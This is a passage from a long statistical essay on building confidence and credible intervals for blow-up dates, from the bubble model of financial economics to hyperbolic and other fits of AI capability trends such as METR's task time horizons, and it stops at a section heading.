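A general way to build an interval is to test every candidate date and keep those the test doesn't reject. *Confidence Sets for the Emergence, Collapse, and Recovery Dates of a Bubble* (2025) does this for a bubble's past turning points, using a likelihood-ratio test. Whether the interval is for those dates or for t_s, its coverage depends on how often the test wrongly rejects the true date, and its length depends on the test's power to reject false ones.

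### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap replaces the formula for the standard error with simulation. Here, we generate many artificial data sets by adding new errors to the fitted curve, refit the curve to each one and collect the estimated dates. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those dates. For the 20 points, we approximated this interval with a large-sample calculation instead of random draws, and it is close to the profile interval. The method assumes that the artificial errors resemble the real ones. If errors carry over from year to year, the simulation has to reproduce that, for example by resampling blocks of consecutive residuals.

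With errors of 10%, about one artificial data set in 40 shows no acceleration, so the refit puts t_s at infinity. Dropping these runs, which software may label as failures to converge, discards evidence about how late the date could be. The upper limit of the 95% interval is thousands of years away if we count them as "never", but only about 95 years after the true date if we drop them.

Straight-line fits can give a date in the past. In the four-point example above, about 5% of artificial data sets would do so because their fitted slope is negative. A program that sorts the dates would put these runs at the early end of the distribution, although they show the least sign of an approaching singularity.

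Dufour notes that bootstrapping doesn't exempt a Wald interval from the impossibility result if the final interval is always finite. Tsao (1998), in *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models*, examined the related practice of computing a valid interval but using it only when it is finite. Under some conditions, the intervals kept this way have a minimum coverage of zero, and this includes Fieller's intervals. The same selection can happen across a literature if forecasters publish only when they find a blow-up date.

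Hwang's bootstrap avoids the problem for ratios by resampling Fieller's test statistic, the height of the line divided by its standard error, instead of the ratio itself. The simulated threshold then replaces 1.96 in the same quadratic inequality, so the result can be unbounded. Franz found that this method performed as well as Fieller's in simulations with normal errors and has an advantage when the errors are skewed. With fewer than about 15 observations, however, all the bootstrap methods Franz tried had slightly less coverage than intended.

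### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian calculation averages over the unknown k and q instead of refitting them at each date:

p(t_s | data) ∝ ∫∫ p(data | t_s, k, q) · p(t_s, k, q) dk dq.

The second factor is the prior. A 95% credible interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end.

For the 20 points, suppose that all levels and growth rates in the middle of the record are equally likely beforehand, and so are all dates in the 100 years after the last observation. The credible interval then runs from roughly 4 years early to 45 years late. If we allow 1,000 years instead of 100, the upper limit moves to about 300 years late, even though the data are the same.

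This happens because the likelihood doesn't fall to zero as t_s moves later. It levels off at the likelihood of an exponential, which is about 0.0003 of the maximum in this example. That is tiny for any one year, but over a long enough range of dates it adds up to a lot of probability. Without a cap on t_s, the total is infinite and there is no posterior distribution. With errors of 10%, the likelihood levels off at 0.13 of the maximum, and the interval's late limit would depend mostly on the cap.

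A better prior here treats equal ratios of remaining time as equally likely, so 5 to 10 years has the same weight as 50 to 100. It gives an interval of about 5 years early to 22 years late, and raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 years moves the late limit by only about a year. It still needs a cap because the total probability grows without limit, although much more slowly.

Late dates go with large exponents, so a prior that makes large values of the exponent q unlikely also makes late dates unlikely. Outside knowledge can justify such a prior, but a forecaster who restricts q to between 0.5 and 2 because the software requires limits makes the same assumption without that knowledge.

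The impossibility result also applies to credible intervals, so those that are always finite have no guaranteed coverage. A forecaster should therefore show how the interval changes under other reasonable priors, particularly when the late limit is close to the cap.

### The financial bubble model

The most elaborate attempt to put an interval around a blow-up date comes from finance. The log-periodic power law singularity model, developed by Didier Sornette and others, describes a bubble as a feedback loop. Traders imitate one another, buying raises the price and the higher price attracts more buying, which produces faster-than-exponential growth. As Filimonov and colleagues write it, the expected logarithm of the price is

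A + B(t_s − t)^m + C(t_s − t)^m · cos(ω·ln(t_s − t) − φ).

The B term represents the acceleration. The cosine adds oscillations, where ω sets their frequency and φ sets their phase. B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the price itself finite at t_s.

In the theory, t_s is the most probable time for a crash or some other change of regime. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of whether AI stocks are in a bubble, notes that the theory concerns the risk of a crash and not its exact timing. The crash may come before t_s, or the bubble may end without one. So even an interval with perfect coverage for t_s would not be an interval for the date of a crash.

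Estimates of t_s from this model were notoriously unstable, partly for computational reasons. Because of the cosine, many combinations of phase and frequency can line up the oscillations with the data, and each produces a separate local minimum of the squared error where a search program could stop. The squared error also had a long, nearly flat valley of good fits along which t_s and ω increased together.

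Filimonov and Sornette had earlier replaced C and φ with two coefficients, C·cos φ and C·sin φ, which enter the equation linearly. Given t_s, m and ω, solving a set of linear equations then yields the other four parameters. This reduced the search from four parameters to three and removed most of the false minima. Refitting m and ω for each trial t_s gives a profile likelihood for t_s.

The ordinary profile can still be too confident, because it gives the other parameters, called nuisance parameters, their best-fitting values at each date and ignores the uncertainty in them. A date that fits well for only one finely tuned combination of nuisance parameters gets the same credit as a date that fits equally well for a wide range of them. The modified profile likelihood, which the statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen proposed in 1983, corrects for this with an extra factor:

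L_m(t_s) = |I(t_s)|^(−1/2) × J(t_s) × L_p(t_s).

Here L_p is the ordinary profile likelihood, and I(t_s) measures how sharply the likelihood peaks in the nuisance parameters at the date t_s. A sharp peak lowers the date's score because only a small range of nuisance parameter values fits the data well. The factor J makes the result independent of how we write the nuisance parameters. J is very hard to calculate for this model, so Filimonov and colleagues used an approximation by Thomas Severini.

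Estimating the variance of the errors is a simpler use of the same method. The ordinary profile likelihood divides the sum of squared residuals by n. This estimate is too small, because fitting the seven parameters removes some of the scatter from the residuals. The modified version divides by n − 7, the usual correction for degrees of freedom.

The correction reversed the ranking of the two candidate dates for the 2015 Shanghai bubble. Under the ordinary profile likelihood, the June date had 0.64 times the likelihood of the July date. Under the modified one, the July date had 0.91 times the likelihood of the June date. The best single date therefore moved 19 days earlier, but the range of acceptable dates hardly changed. The range also hardly changed in many other cases, so most of the benefit seems to come from reporting a range instead of a single date.

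Filimonov and colleagues report a likelihood interval, which contains every date with more than 5% of the maximum modified likelihood. This is not a 95% confidence interval. In a well-behaved problem with one parameter, a 5% cutoff would correspond to about 98.6% confidence. They did not convert their intervals this way because their likelihoods were lopsided and sometimes had two peaks, and calibrating them by simulation would have taken a lot of computation. They also rejected Wald intervals because of the likelihoods' shape, and avoided a Bayesian calculation because it would have needed a prior.

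One test of the method used a single artificial price series, generated from the model with small independent errors. At 192 and 161 days before the true date, t_s, the method could not find it, partly because it searched only 150 days ahead. At 131 and 100 days, fits to long stretches of data (more than 300 to 400 days) began to converge on the true date. At 70 and 39 days, fits to shorter stretches did too. Once the date had passed, the intervals became extremely narrow. The method is therefore much better at confirming a turning point that has just happened than at predicting one.

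The three real bubbles gave mixed results:

- **US stocks, 1987.** By mid-April, fits to almost all lengths of data gave a high likelihood to October, when the crash came.
- **US technology stocks, 2000.** On 9 February, fits to 100 to 350 days pointed to the true peak, around April. On the other analysis dates, the fits either failed the model's plausibility checks or pointed to a different time.
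- **Chinese stocks, 2015.** Fits to 400 to 500 days found the June peak as early as April. On 12 June, the day of the peak, fits to 160 days or less put t_s at about that day, but fits to 180 to 350 days put it 20 to 30 or 60 to 90 days ahead.

Fits to different lengths of data converged on one date for the artificial series but often continued to disagree for real prices, which Filimonov and colleagues attribute to errors in the model itself. A forecaster in June 2015 would have had to choose between several narrow intervals, each conditional on a different length of data, and the theory doesn't specify which length to use. All three cases were famous bubbles that had already burst, so they can't show how often the method would give a date when there is no bubble.

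Some intervals were artifacts of the search limits. For Shanghai, when the fit covered more than 550 days, the best-fitting date was beyond the 150-day limit, so the program took the limit as the best date and built a spurious interval next to it. Plausibility checks can also mislead if they use only the point estimate. The June solution had an estimated ω of 5.85, below the required minimum of 6, but the likelihood interval for ω ran from 5.47 to 6.07, so rejecting the solution would have discarded a date that fitted about as well as any other.

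### Criticism and later tests of the bubble model

Before this work, forecasters usually obtained a range for the singularity date t_s by changing the start and end of the data, refitting the model, and collecting the fitted dates. Brée and colleagues object that their spread need not match the real uncertainty, since the fits share most of their data and the dates vary because t_s is poorly determined. They suggest that Bayesian methods designed for such models could give trustworthy ranges from a single price history.

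The paper's example, if anything, understates the problem. It uses a standard deviation of half the remaining time to derive an 80% window of plus or minus a third of that time. For a Gaussian distribution with that standard deviation, the 80% window is plus or minus nearly two-thirds of the remaining time, and plus or minus a third covers only about 50%.

Brée and colleagues also dispute the model's record. Other researchers had identified five bubbles in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 and claimed that each came before a well-known crash. Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and found 12 in that period. Only two of these crashes matched the five claimed successes.

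The model's best-known failure was a 2002 forecast that the US stock market would follow a declining log-periodic path. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market bubbles* (2009) acknowledges that the economists Lux and Rosser raised severe objections after the forecast failed. It argues that predicting the end of a bubble differs from extrapolating a decline, so successes and failures should be counted separately for each. That is reasonable if forecasters make the distinction in advance, but making it after a failure removes an unfavorable case from the record.

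Later users of the model have also adopted a "confidence indicator", which *The 2020 Global Stock Market Crash* (2021) describes as the share of data windows in which the fitted curve passes a set of checks. One check requires t_s to fall after the last observation by no more than a third of the window's length. Fits with later dates count as evidence against a bubble, but they don't widen any range of dates for its end. The indicator is therefore not a confidence level, and a value of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of intervals for t_s contain it or that a crash has an 80% chance of happening.

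Petrillo's *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models* (2021) reports a larger test, which used 565 simulations of a chaotic system with sudden transitions. The test was harder than usual because the data didn't come from the fitted formula. One fitting method, which first removed an exponential trend, had errors about a hundred times larger than a method similar to the one Filimonov and colleagues used. The more accurate method's average error did not differ significantly whether the data stopped at a half, a third or a quarter of the final peak.

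Petrillo takes this as an answer to Feigenbaum's criticism that the fits aren't specific to the period just before a crash. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the errors did shrink slightly closer to the transition. The test also measured only the error of the single best date, not how often an interval contained the true date.

*Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) compares intervals with known dates by fitting a version of the model to anomalies recorded before two Chinese earthquakes of the 1970s. All the confidence intervals for t_s contained the true time, with standard errors of less than a day. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew when the earthquakes had happened, and a few successes are weak evidence of coverage. A procedure with a true coverage of only 70% would succeed five times out of five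 about 17% of the time.

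## Whether the data contain a blow-up date at all

A simple hyperbola fitted to a growing quantity always gives a blow-up date, even if the quantity will never blow up. Suppose that y grows exponentially at exactly 5% a year, and an analyst fits y = k/(t_s − t) to the logarithms of 20 yearly observations. The best fit puts t_s about 12 years after the last observation. With measurement errors of 5%, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about ±1.5 years, even though y never blows up. A routine goodness-of-fit test would reject the hyperbola only about half the time. If the analyst repeated the fit every year with the latest 20 observations, the estimated t_s would always be about 12 years after the latest one.

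The hyperbola's percentage growth rate is 1/(t_s − t), so any positive growth rate implies a blow-up date. To find out whether the data contain such a date, we need a family of curves that also includes growth that never blows up.

### When the date goes to infinity

Adding a constant to the hyperbola gives such a family. Let u be time measured from the middle of the record, and let D be the time from the middle of the record to t_s. Then

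k/(t_s − t) + c = a + b·u/(1 − u/D),

where a = c + k/D is the curve's level in the middle of the record and b = k/D² is its slope there. An infinite D leaves only the straight line a + b·u, and for a large but finite D the curve differs from that line by about b·u²/D. The data can therefore tell us about t_s only through the bend in the curve, which is usually the hardest feature to measure.

The power law with a free exponent works the same way on a logarithmic scale. If r is the growth rate in the middle of the record, then q = r·D and

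ln y = a − r·D·ln(1 − u/D) ≈ a + r·u + r·u²/(2D).

Here a is the logarithm of y in the middle of the record. The last term is the bend, and without it the curve is an ordinary exponential.

In both families, 1/D is easier to work with than the date, because the fitted curve changes smoothly as 1/D passes through zero, the value that means no blow-up date. Suppose an analyst estimates 1/D as 0.04 per year, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.09. The best-fitting date is 25 years after the middle of the record, but the interval for the date runs from 11 years to never. An analyst who quoted a latest date would be ignoring the part of the 1/D interval at or below zero.

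Even if growth is hyperbolic, the data may not rule out an exponential until quite late. The table below shows the 20-point example at different distances from t_s, with the exponent still unknown. As before, a misfit above 3.84 rejects the exponential.

| Years from the last observation to t_s | Misfit of the best exponential |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 16 |

The exponential crosses the threshold about 17 years before the blow-up. Until then, a forecaster who didn't know the exponent would typically have to report an interval with no upper end, even though the blow-up was real.

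### Looking for a series with a pole

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* ran into the straight-line limit with real data. Its five series were:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys, on a logarithmic scale
- the time between major model releases, inverted so that shorter gaps count as progress
- the share of code that AI writes, using figures for the coding assistant Copilot
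- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour on the preprint server arXiv in the previous 12 months

The five series together gave no finite date, so the post kept a series only if its own R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, peaked before the last trial date. Only the paper count passed. Its R² peaked on a Tuesday in 2034, a date the post gives to the millisecond, with a 95% interval from a profile likelihood.

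An R² peak is weak evidence of a pole. If a series is a straight line plus random errors, it will bend upwards about as often as downwards, and an upward bend is enough to produce a peak at some finite date. The Copilot series had only two points, so a curve with two free constants fits it perfectly whatever the date. If the other four series were really straight lines with independent errors, the chance that at least one would bend upwards would be 94%. The chance that at least one would pass the post's rule is somewhat lower, because some peaks would lie beyond the grid.

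The upward bend in the paper count may well be real, but exponential growth also bends upward. Matching the bend of a hyperbola to that of an exponential with growth rate r puts the hyperbola's pole at a distance D ≈ 2/r from the middle of the record. A count that grew exponentially at 25% a year would therefore show a "pole" roughly eight years after the middle of the record. The post assumed that a blow-up date exists, because it ruled out exponentials at the outset on the grounds that they never reach infinity in finite time.

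The other series couldn't do much to correct this. A share of code can't exceed 100%, and the practical ceiling for MMLU is lower. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors and that frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A score with a ceiling has to flatten even if the models' ability is accelerating.

The post also reports the effect of dropping each series in turn. Removing any series other than the paper count left the date unchanged. As the post acknowledges, this means those series had no influence on the date, not that the date is robust. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, correcting them did not move the date by even a millisecond. The post concludes that human excitement about AI is accelerating while the machines improve steadily.

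An interval computed after such a search is too narrow because it is calculated as if the analyst had looked only at the chosen series. An ordinary 95% interval will wrongly rule out a straight line, in favour of a future blow-up date, for about 2.5% of series whose true trend is straight. If an analyst can choose among five independent straight series, the chance of at least one such error is 12%. With 20 combinations of series, curve and starting year, it would be about 40% if the combinations were independent. Every interval published from these errors would be wrong, because a straight trend has no blow-up date.

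The simplest correction for testing five series is to require 99% confidence for each, which raises the misfit threshold from 3.84 to 6.63. A better one is to run the entire procedure, including the search, on artificial series without a pole and count how often it produces a date. Neither would correct for the overlap between successive 12-month counts, which share most of their papers.

### A pole or a change of slope

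Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted later data. It used four measures of AI ability: Epoch's Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a quadratic, an exponential, and the hyperbola a + b/(t_s − t).

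Epoch fitted every curve to a short stretch of data, measured the errors on later data, then added one more observation to the stretch and repeated the process. The main score was the average error within six months of the end of the fitted data, a horizon Epoch chose in advance. Testing on later data guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits the past closely but forecasts badly.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. For these, the pair of separate lines performed best, with a jump in ability when reasoning models arrived and a trend about two to three times as steep afterwards. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. These results differ from the Tuesday post, whose ability measures looked linear, partly because Epoch's indexes cover a much wider range of ability than MMLU.

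The pair of lines has no blow-up date, because on the logarithmic time-horizon scale it represents exponential growth, first at one rate and then at a higher one. *METR Time Horizons* also describes the data this way, with horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year more recently. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

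Fitting a hyperbola to a trend whose slope increased only once will still produce a blow-up date. In a three-year record, for example, the horizon might grow at a threefold annual rate for the first half and a tenfold annual rate for the second, with no acceleration within either half. A hyperbola for the logarithm that passes through the start, middle and end of this record goes to infinity about 2.7 years after the record ends.

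Epoch's result does not rule out a pole. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. To see which curves were close to the best, it removed single observations (or blocks containing 10% of the data) and checked whether the ranking changed. It calls this an approximate check, not a formal test.

Six-month forecasts also have little power to detect a distant pole. Suppose a three-year record follows a hyperbola whose pole is ten years after the middle of the record. Six months after the record ends, the hyperbola will be ahead of the best-fitting straight line by nearly five months' worth of progress. If the pole is 30 years after the middle, the difference is about six weeks' worth, which would be very hard to see in a handful of model releases.

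### A ceiling from the same data

Curves that level off can fit the record too. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. A sigmoid grows fastest at its inflection point, which the fit put in the past, on 6 June 2025. A more elaborate model multiplied a sigmoid for basic ability by a term for reasoning. It put the inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026, and implied a plateau soon after the second.

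The single sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27 on the raw horizons, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because its fit minimized that error while METR's minimized errors in the logarithms of the horizons. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and both scores come from the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

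Later measurements quickly ruled out the single sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point, with a horizon of 137 minutes. Since the curve fitted the data closely, its ceiling can't have been much above five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The two-part model has also done badly so far, because METR's November figures show continued exponential growth.

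METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why it doesn't fit sigmoids. The left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Estimating a blow-up date has the same problem in the other direction, because the analyst is again using a slight bend in the data to estimate a feature of the curve that lies well outside them.

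### Four shapes and a prior

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, used a Bayesian model from educational testing. The model estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of successes and failures. In this model, tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty. The reanalysis then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling.

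All four fitted about equally well. The main score, which measures how well a curve predicts observations left out of the fit, differed by at most about six points. A member of METR's team pointed out that the analysis had omitted AI models from before 2024 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full record best. With those included, the scores differed by at most about three points.

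The forecasts differed much more. The table gives the mean date and 95% credible interval for reaching 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years.

| Shape of ability growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
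| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

For the 125-year horizon, changing from a straight line to a quadratic moves the mean date by 31 months, more than the 28-month width of the straight line's 95% interval. Anyone who takes all four shapes seriously should give a range from mid-2028 to never, which no single row of the table shows.

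These dates are for crossing a finite threshold. The reanalysis also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity, and the posterior distribution for t_s was almost the same as the prior. The likelihood was nearly flat, so the data barely favored any date over another. If the prior had been uniform from the start of 2027 to the start of 2047, the 95% credible interval would have run from mid-2027 to mid-2046. That interval would just be the prior with 2.5% cut off each end, though a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about AI.

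The power-law fit did favour some acceleration, but acceleration alone doesn't imply a blow-up date.

According to the reanalysis, all of its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human time for each task as known. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the times from about 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length. For tasks no one had completed, researchers had to guess the length, and METR estimated that 80% of these guesses were within a factor of four.

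### Errors in the newest measurements

Evidence of an upward bend comes mostly from the latest models, which METR measures least reliably. In March 2026, its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Several of the errors that METR's March post discusses also bias the estimates in the same direction. A mistake in the fitting procedure had raised the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, and correcting it lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Noise in the task lengths probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models too, because the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. One rough correction reduces the top horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

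The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. Without the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' estimates changed by only 5% to 10%. If horizons double every four months, that drop equals about three months of progress. METR thinks the high scores on the public tasks were legitimate, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. But a bend in the trend that depends on one or two recent models can largely disappear after a defensible change in the analysis.

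These are reasons to doubt the size of the bend, but they don't imply that AI progress is slow. An error that is small compared with the growth since 2019 still makes an exponential look like the start of a blow-up if it inflates only the newest points.

### The human-relative horizon

The best statistical case for a blow-up date in these data uses a different measure of ability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues against METR's fixed 50% success standard because people also fail more often at longer tasks. On METR's fitted curve, its human testers would succeed at only 22% of 16-hour tasks. The post therefore measures a language model's ability by the longest task at which it is at least as reliable as the testers.

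METR's method makes the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), a straight line in the logarithm of task length L:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β·log₂ L.

The intercept α measures reliability on very short tasks, and the slope β is negative because success falls with length. If α_h and β_h are the human values, the two lines cross at a length H given by

log₂ H = (α − α_h)/(β_h − β).

This H is the human-relative horizon. For GPT-5 it was about 4.5 hours, compared with 137 minutes on the usual 50% measure.

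Language models already had better intercepts than the testers but steeper slopes. If a model's slope matched the human one, the denominator would be zero and H would be infinite. An infinite H would mean only that the model was more reliable than the testers at every task length, which isn't physically absurd the way an infinite population is. The usual 50% horizon becomes infinite only if success stops falling with task length. The post's reason for expecting a pole therefore doesn't depend on the shape of the past trend.

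It also compared an exponential with a hyperbola using Akaike weights. These convert each curve's likelihood, with a penalty for extra parameters, into scores that add up to 1. The human-relative horizon gave the hyperbola 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. For METR's 50% horizon, the hyperbola got 0.45 and the exponential 0.55. The fitted blow-up date depended on how good people were assumed to be at long tasks:

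| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | Fitted date on which models surpass people at every length |
| --- | --- |
| 22%, from METR's testers | 2 September 2026 |
| 50%, hypothetical | 28 December 2026 |
| 80%, hypothetical | 16 April 2027 |

The stronger baselines matter because METR thinks its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks.

After most of this analysis was complete, METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. The human-relative horizon jumped from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. The model slope had gone from −0.58 to −0.40, and the human slope was −0.38, so the denominator, which is the difference between the two slopes, fell from 0.20 to 0.02.

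The post presents this as support for a hyperbola but warns against taking the number literally. With the rounded slopes, changing −0.40 to −0.41 would reduce the horizon from 844,000 years to about 110 years. Against the 50% baseline, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes. The new model shows either a blow-up or a small decline, depending on what is assumed about human performance, which nobody had measured.

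The Akaike weight of 0.99 is also less decisive than it sounds, because it compares only two curves and can't show that a hyperbola fits better than a change of slope. The analysis reasonably left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which METR had used makeshift measurements, but the post says the weights are quite sensitive to which AI models are included.

The theoretical argument doesn't quite support the fitted curve either. If the slope gap closes at a steady rate while the numerator stays about the same, log₂ H is proportional to 1/(t_s − t), so the logarithm of the horizon follows a hyperbola, as a commenter also pointed out. The post fitted a hyperbola to the horizon itself and mentions the alternative only as a possibility. Directly extrapolating the trend in the slopes gave a date around 2029, with large error bounds. The post favors the earlier dates because the slopes are so noisy.

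A more serious problem is that the slopes may not be converging on the human slope. Hilton, who works on AI safety at ARC, tabulated the slopes from METR's original data. The model closest to the human slope of −0.39 was GPT-2, the weakest in the table, at −0.49. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest, was at −0.70. In response to a similar objection, the human-relative post reports that the trend among OpenAI's later models is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04) and becomes stronger when Opus 4.5 is included.

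METR's March post gives another reason to doubt that the data contain a blow-up date. The METR model that best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit gave every language model the same slope, so much of the apparent variation in slopes is probably noise. If the common slope is steeper than the human one, the denominator of the human-relative horizon stays constant, and steady improvement in the intercept produces exponential growth with no pole.

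Occasional failures on easy tasks also make the fitted slope shallower. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the fitted curve became much steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. On the human-relative measure, mistakes on short tasks can also bring a model's slope closer to the human slope and help produce an enormous horizon. The earlier fitting mistake had already made the slopes slightly too shallow, and METR didn't correct it until after the Opus 4.5 result.

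The September 2026 date has passed. By the post's own account, Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with METR's testers months earlier, so later events don't clearly refute the forecast for the weakest baseline. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published METR's newer evaluations on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These tasks differ from the software tasks behind the forecast, so they don't test its formula. But passing the testers' extrapolated success rate on software tasks evidently did not make the models better than people at research work in general.

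### Reasons outside the data

If the data can't determine whether there is a pole, any argument for one has to rest on an explanation of why growth should accelerate. Hilton, writing after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, argued that a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons deserves less than about 5% weight. Hilton still thought growth was fairly likely to become superexponential once AI speeds up AI research, but saw almost no information about this in the existing measurements.

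The main argument is that the recent acceleration comes from a new training method, used for reasoning models, that started with little compute, so developers could scale it up very quickly. Once it costs about as much as older methods, its compute can grow only as fast as theirs, and the trend should return to roughly its earlier rate. Another new method could produce another spurt, but we can't predict when from the shape of the current one.

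Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. Tasks that are twice as long provide feedback half as often, so training on them should take about twice as much compute. Exponentially growing compute would then give exponentially growing horizons.

A member of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts include a superexponential option, mostly agreed about the data but disagreed about "meta-skills", the general abilities that let people keep making progress on projects of any length. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks seems to require new planning and error-correction skills, while going from one million years to ten million seems to require hardly any. If so, each doubling should be easier than the last, and an AI with all the necessary skills might have an infinite horizon.

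Hilton replied that real systems always have some chance of error. A system that completes 99% of million-year tasks should complete fewer than 99% of ten-million-year tasks, since even doing ten million-year tasks in a row gives it more chances to fail. I find this convincing as an argument against an infinite horizon, but it allows a long period of superexponential growth. In a January post on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth. It adds that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to how superexponential the growth is, and that there is little data on this.

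Hilton also suggested forecasting by extending an exponential fitted to a period as long as the forecast, so that a one-year forecast uses the last year of data. Recent models' time horizons had been doubling about every four months, a rate that would take GPT-5's 137 minutes to about 31 hours by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Allowing for METR's change of tasks, the forecast from Hilton's rule was therefore somewhat low but close. A simple hyperbola whose next doubling took four months in August 2025 would have gone to infinity in April 2026. More gradual superexponential curves remain possible.

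One of Hilton's premises, that AI was contributing too little to AI research to affect the trend, has become weaker since 2025. Newsroom America reports a November 2026 METR study which found that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. A constant factor of two would only make the exponential steeper. For growth to stay superexponential, the factor would have to keep rising as the models improve.

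Mathematics could provide stronger evidence against Hilton's view, a possibility Hilton has raised. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described AI progressing in successive years from problems that take a person five seconds to ones that take a minute, ten minutes and then about 100 minutes. At that rate of roughly tenfold growth a year, the next step should have been problems that take about 15 hours. Instead, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and some mathematicians spend thousands of hours on a single problem.

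Hilton says a careful study confirming this break would be substantial evidence against the exponential argument. The study would have to account for the computation used and the open problems that AI tried and failed to solve. It would also need a fixed success rate, because solving one famous problem doesn't show that AI can solve half of all problems that hard.

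## How the assumed curve and error scale move the date

Even a forecaster with outside reasons to expect a blow-up date must choose a family of curves and an error scale before estimating the date from data. In *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, the LessWrong user Valentin2026 fitted y = k/(t_s − t)^q to METR's 50% time horizons up to GPT-5. Valentin2026 took the idea from physics, where some quantities diverge as a power law near a phase transition. The post gives the date for each of five fixed whole-number values of q, and the gap between that date and when the curve passes a one-month horizon.

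| Exponent q | Blow-up date | Curve passes a one-month horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 5 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 4 April 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 16 October 2026 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 14 December 2026 |

The blow-up dates span 25 months, but the dates for a one-month horizon span only 13. The curve reaches a finite threshold closer to the data, so that date depends less on the exponent.

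After the first, the blow-up dates are almost evenly spaced, about 195 days apart. The growth rate of the curve is q/(t_s − t). If the data fix that rate at g around some moment t*, then

t_s ≈ t* + q/g,

and each extra unit of q adds 1/g to the date. With t* in early April 2025 and 1/g equal to 196 days, this formula reproduces the last four dates to within about three days. A growth rate of 1/196 per day means that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. So the fits for q = 2 to 5 agree about how fast the horizon was growing in spring 2025 and disagree only about q. Nothing in the formula stops at q = 5, and q = 10 would give August 2030.

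An interval computed at one exponent can't reflect this disagreement. If the standard error of g is 10%, the date at q = 3 has a standard error of 59 days, and its 95% interval runs from late July 2026 to early March 2027. That interval excludes the dates for all the other exponents in the table. More data would narrow it around 15 November 2026, even if the true exponent were 5. Estimating q along with the date would better reflect the uncertainty, but the two are hard to separate, as in the 20-point example.

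### How the post chose its exponent

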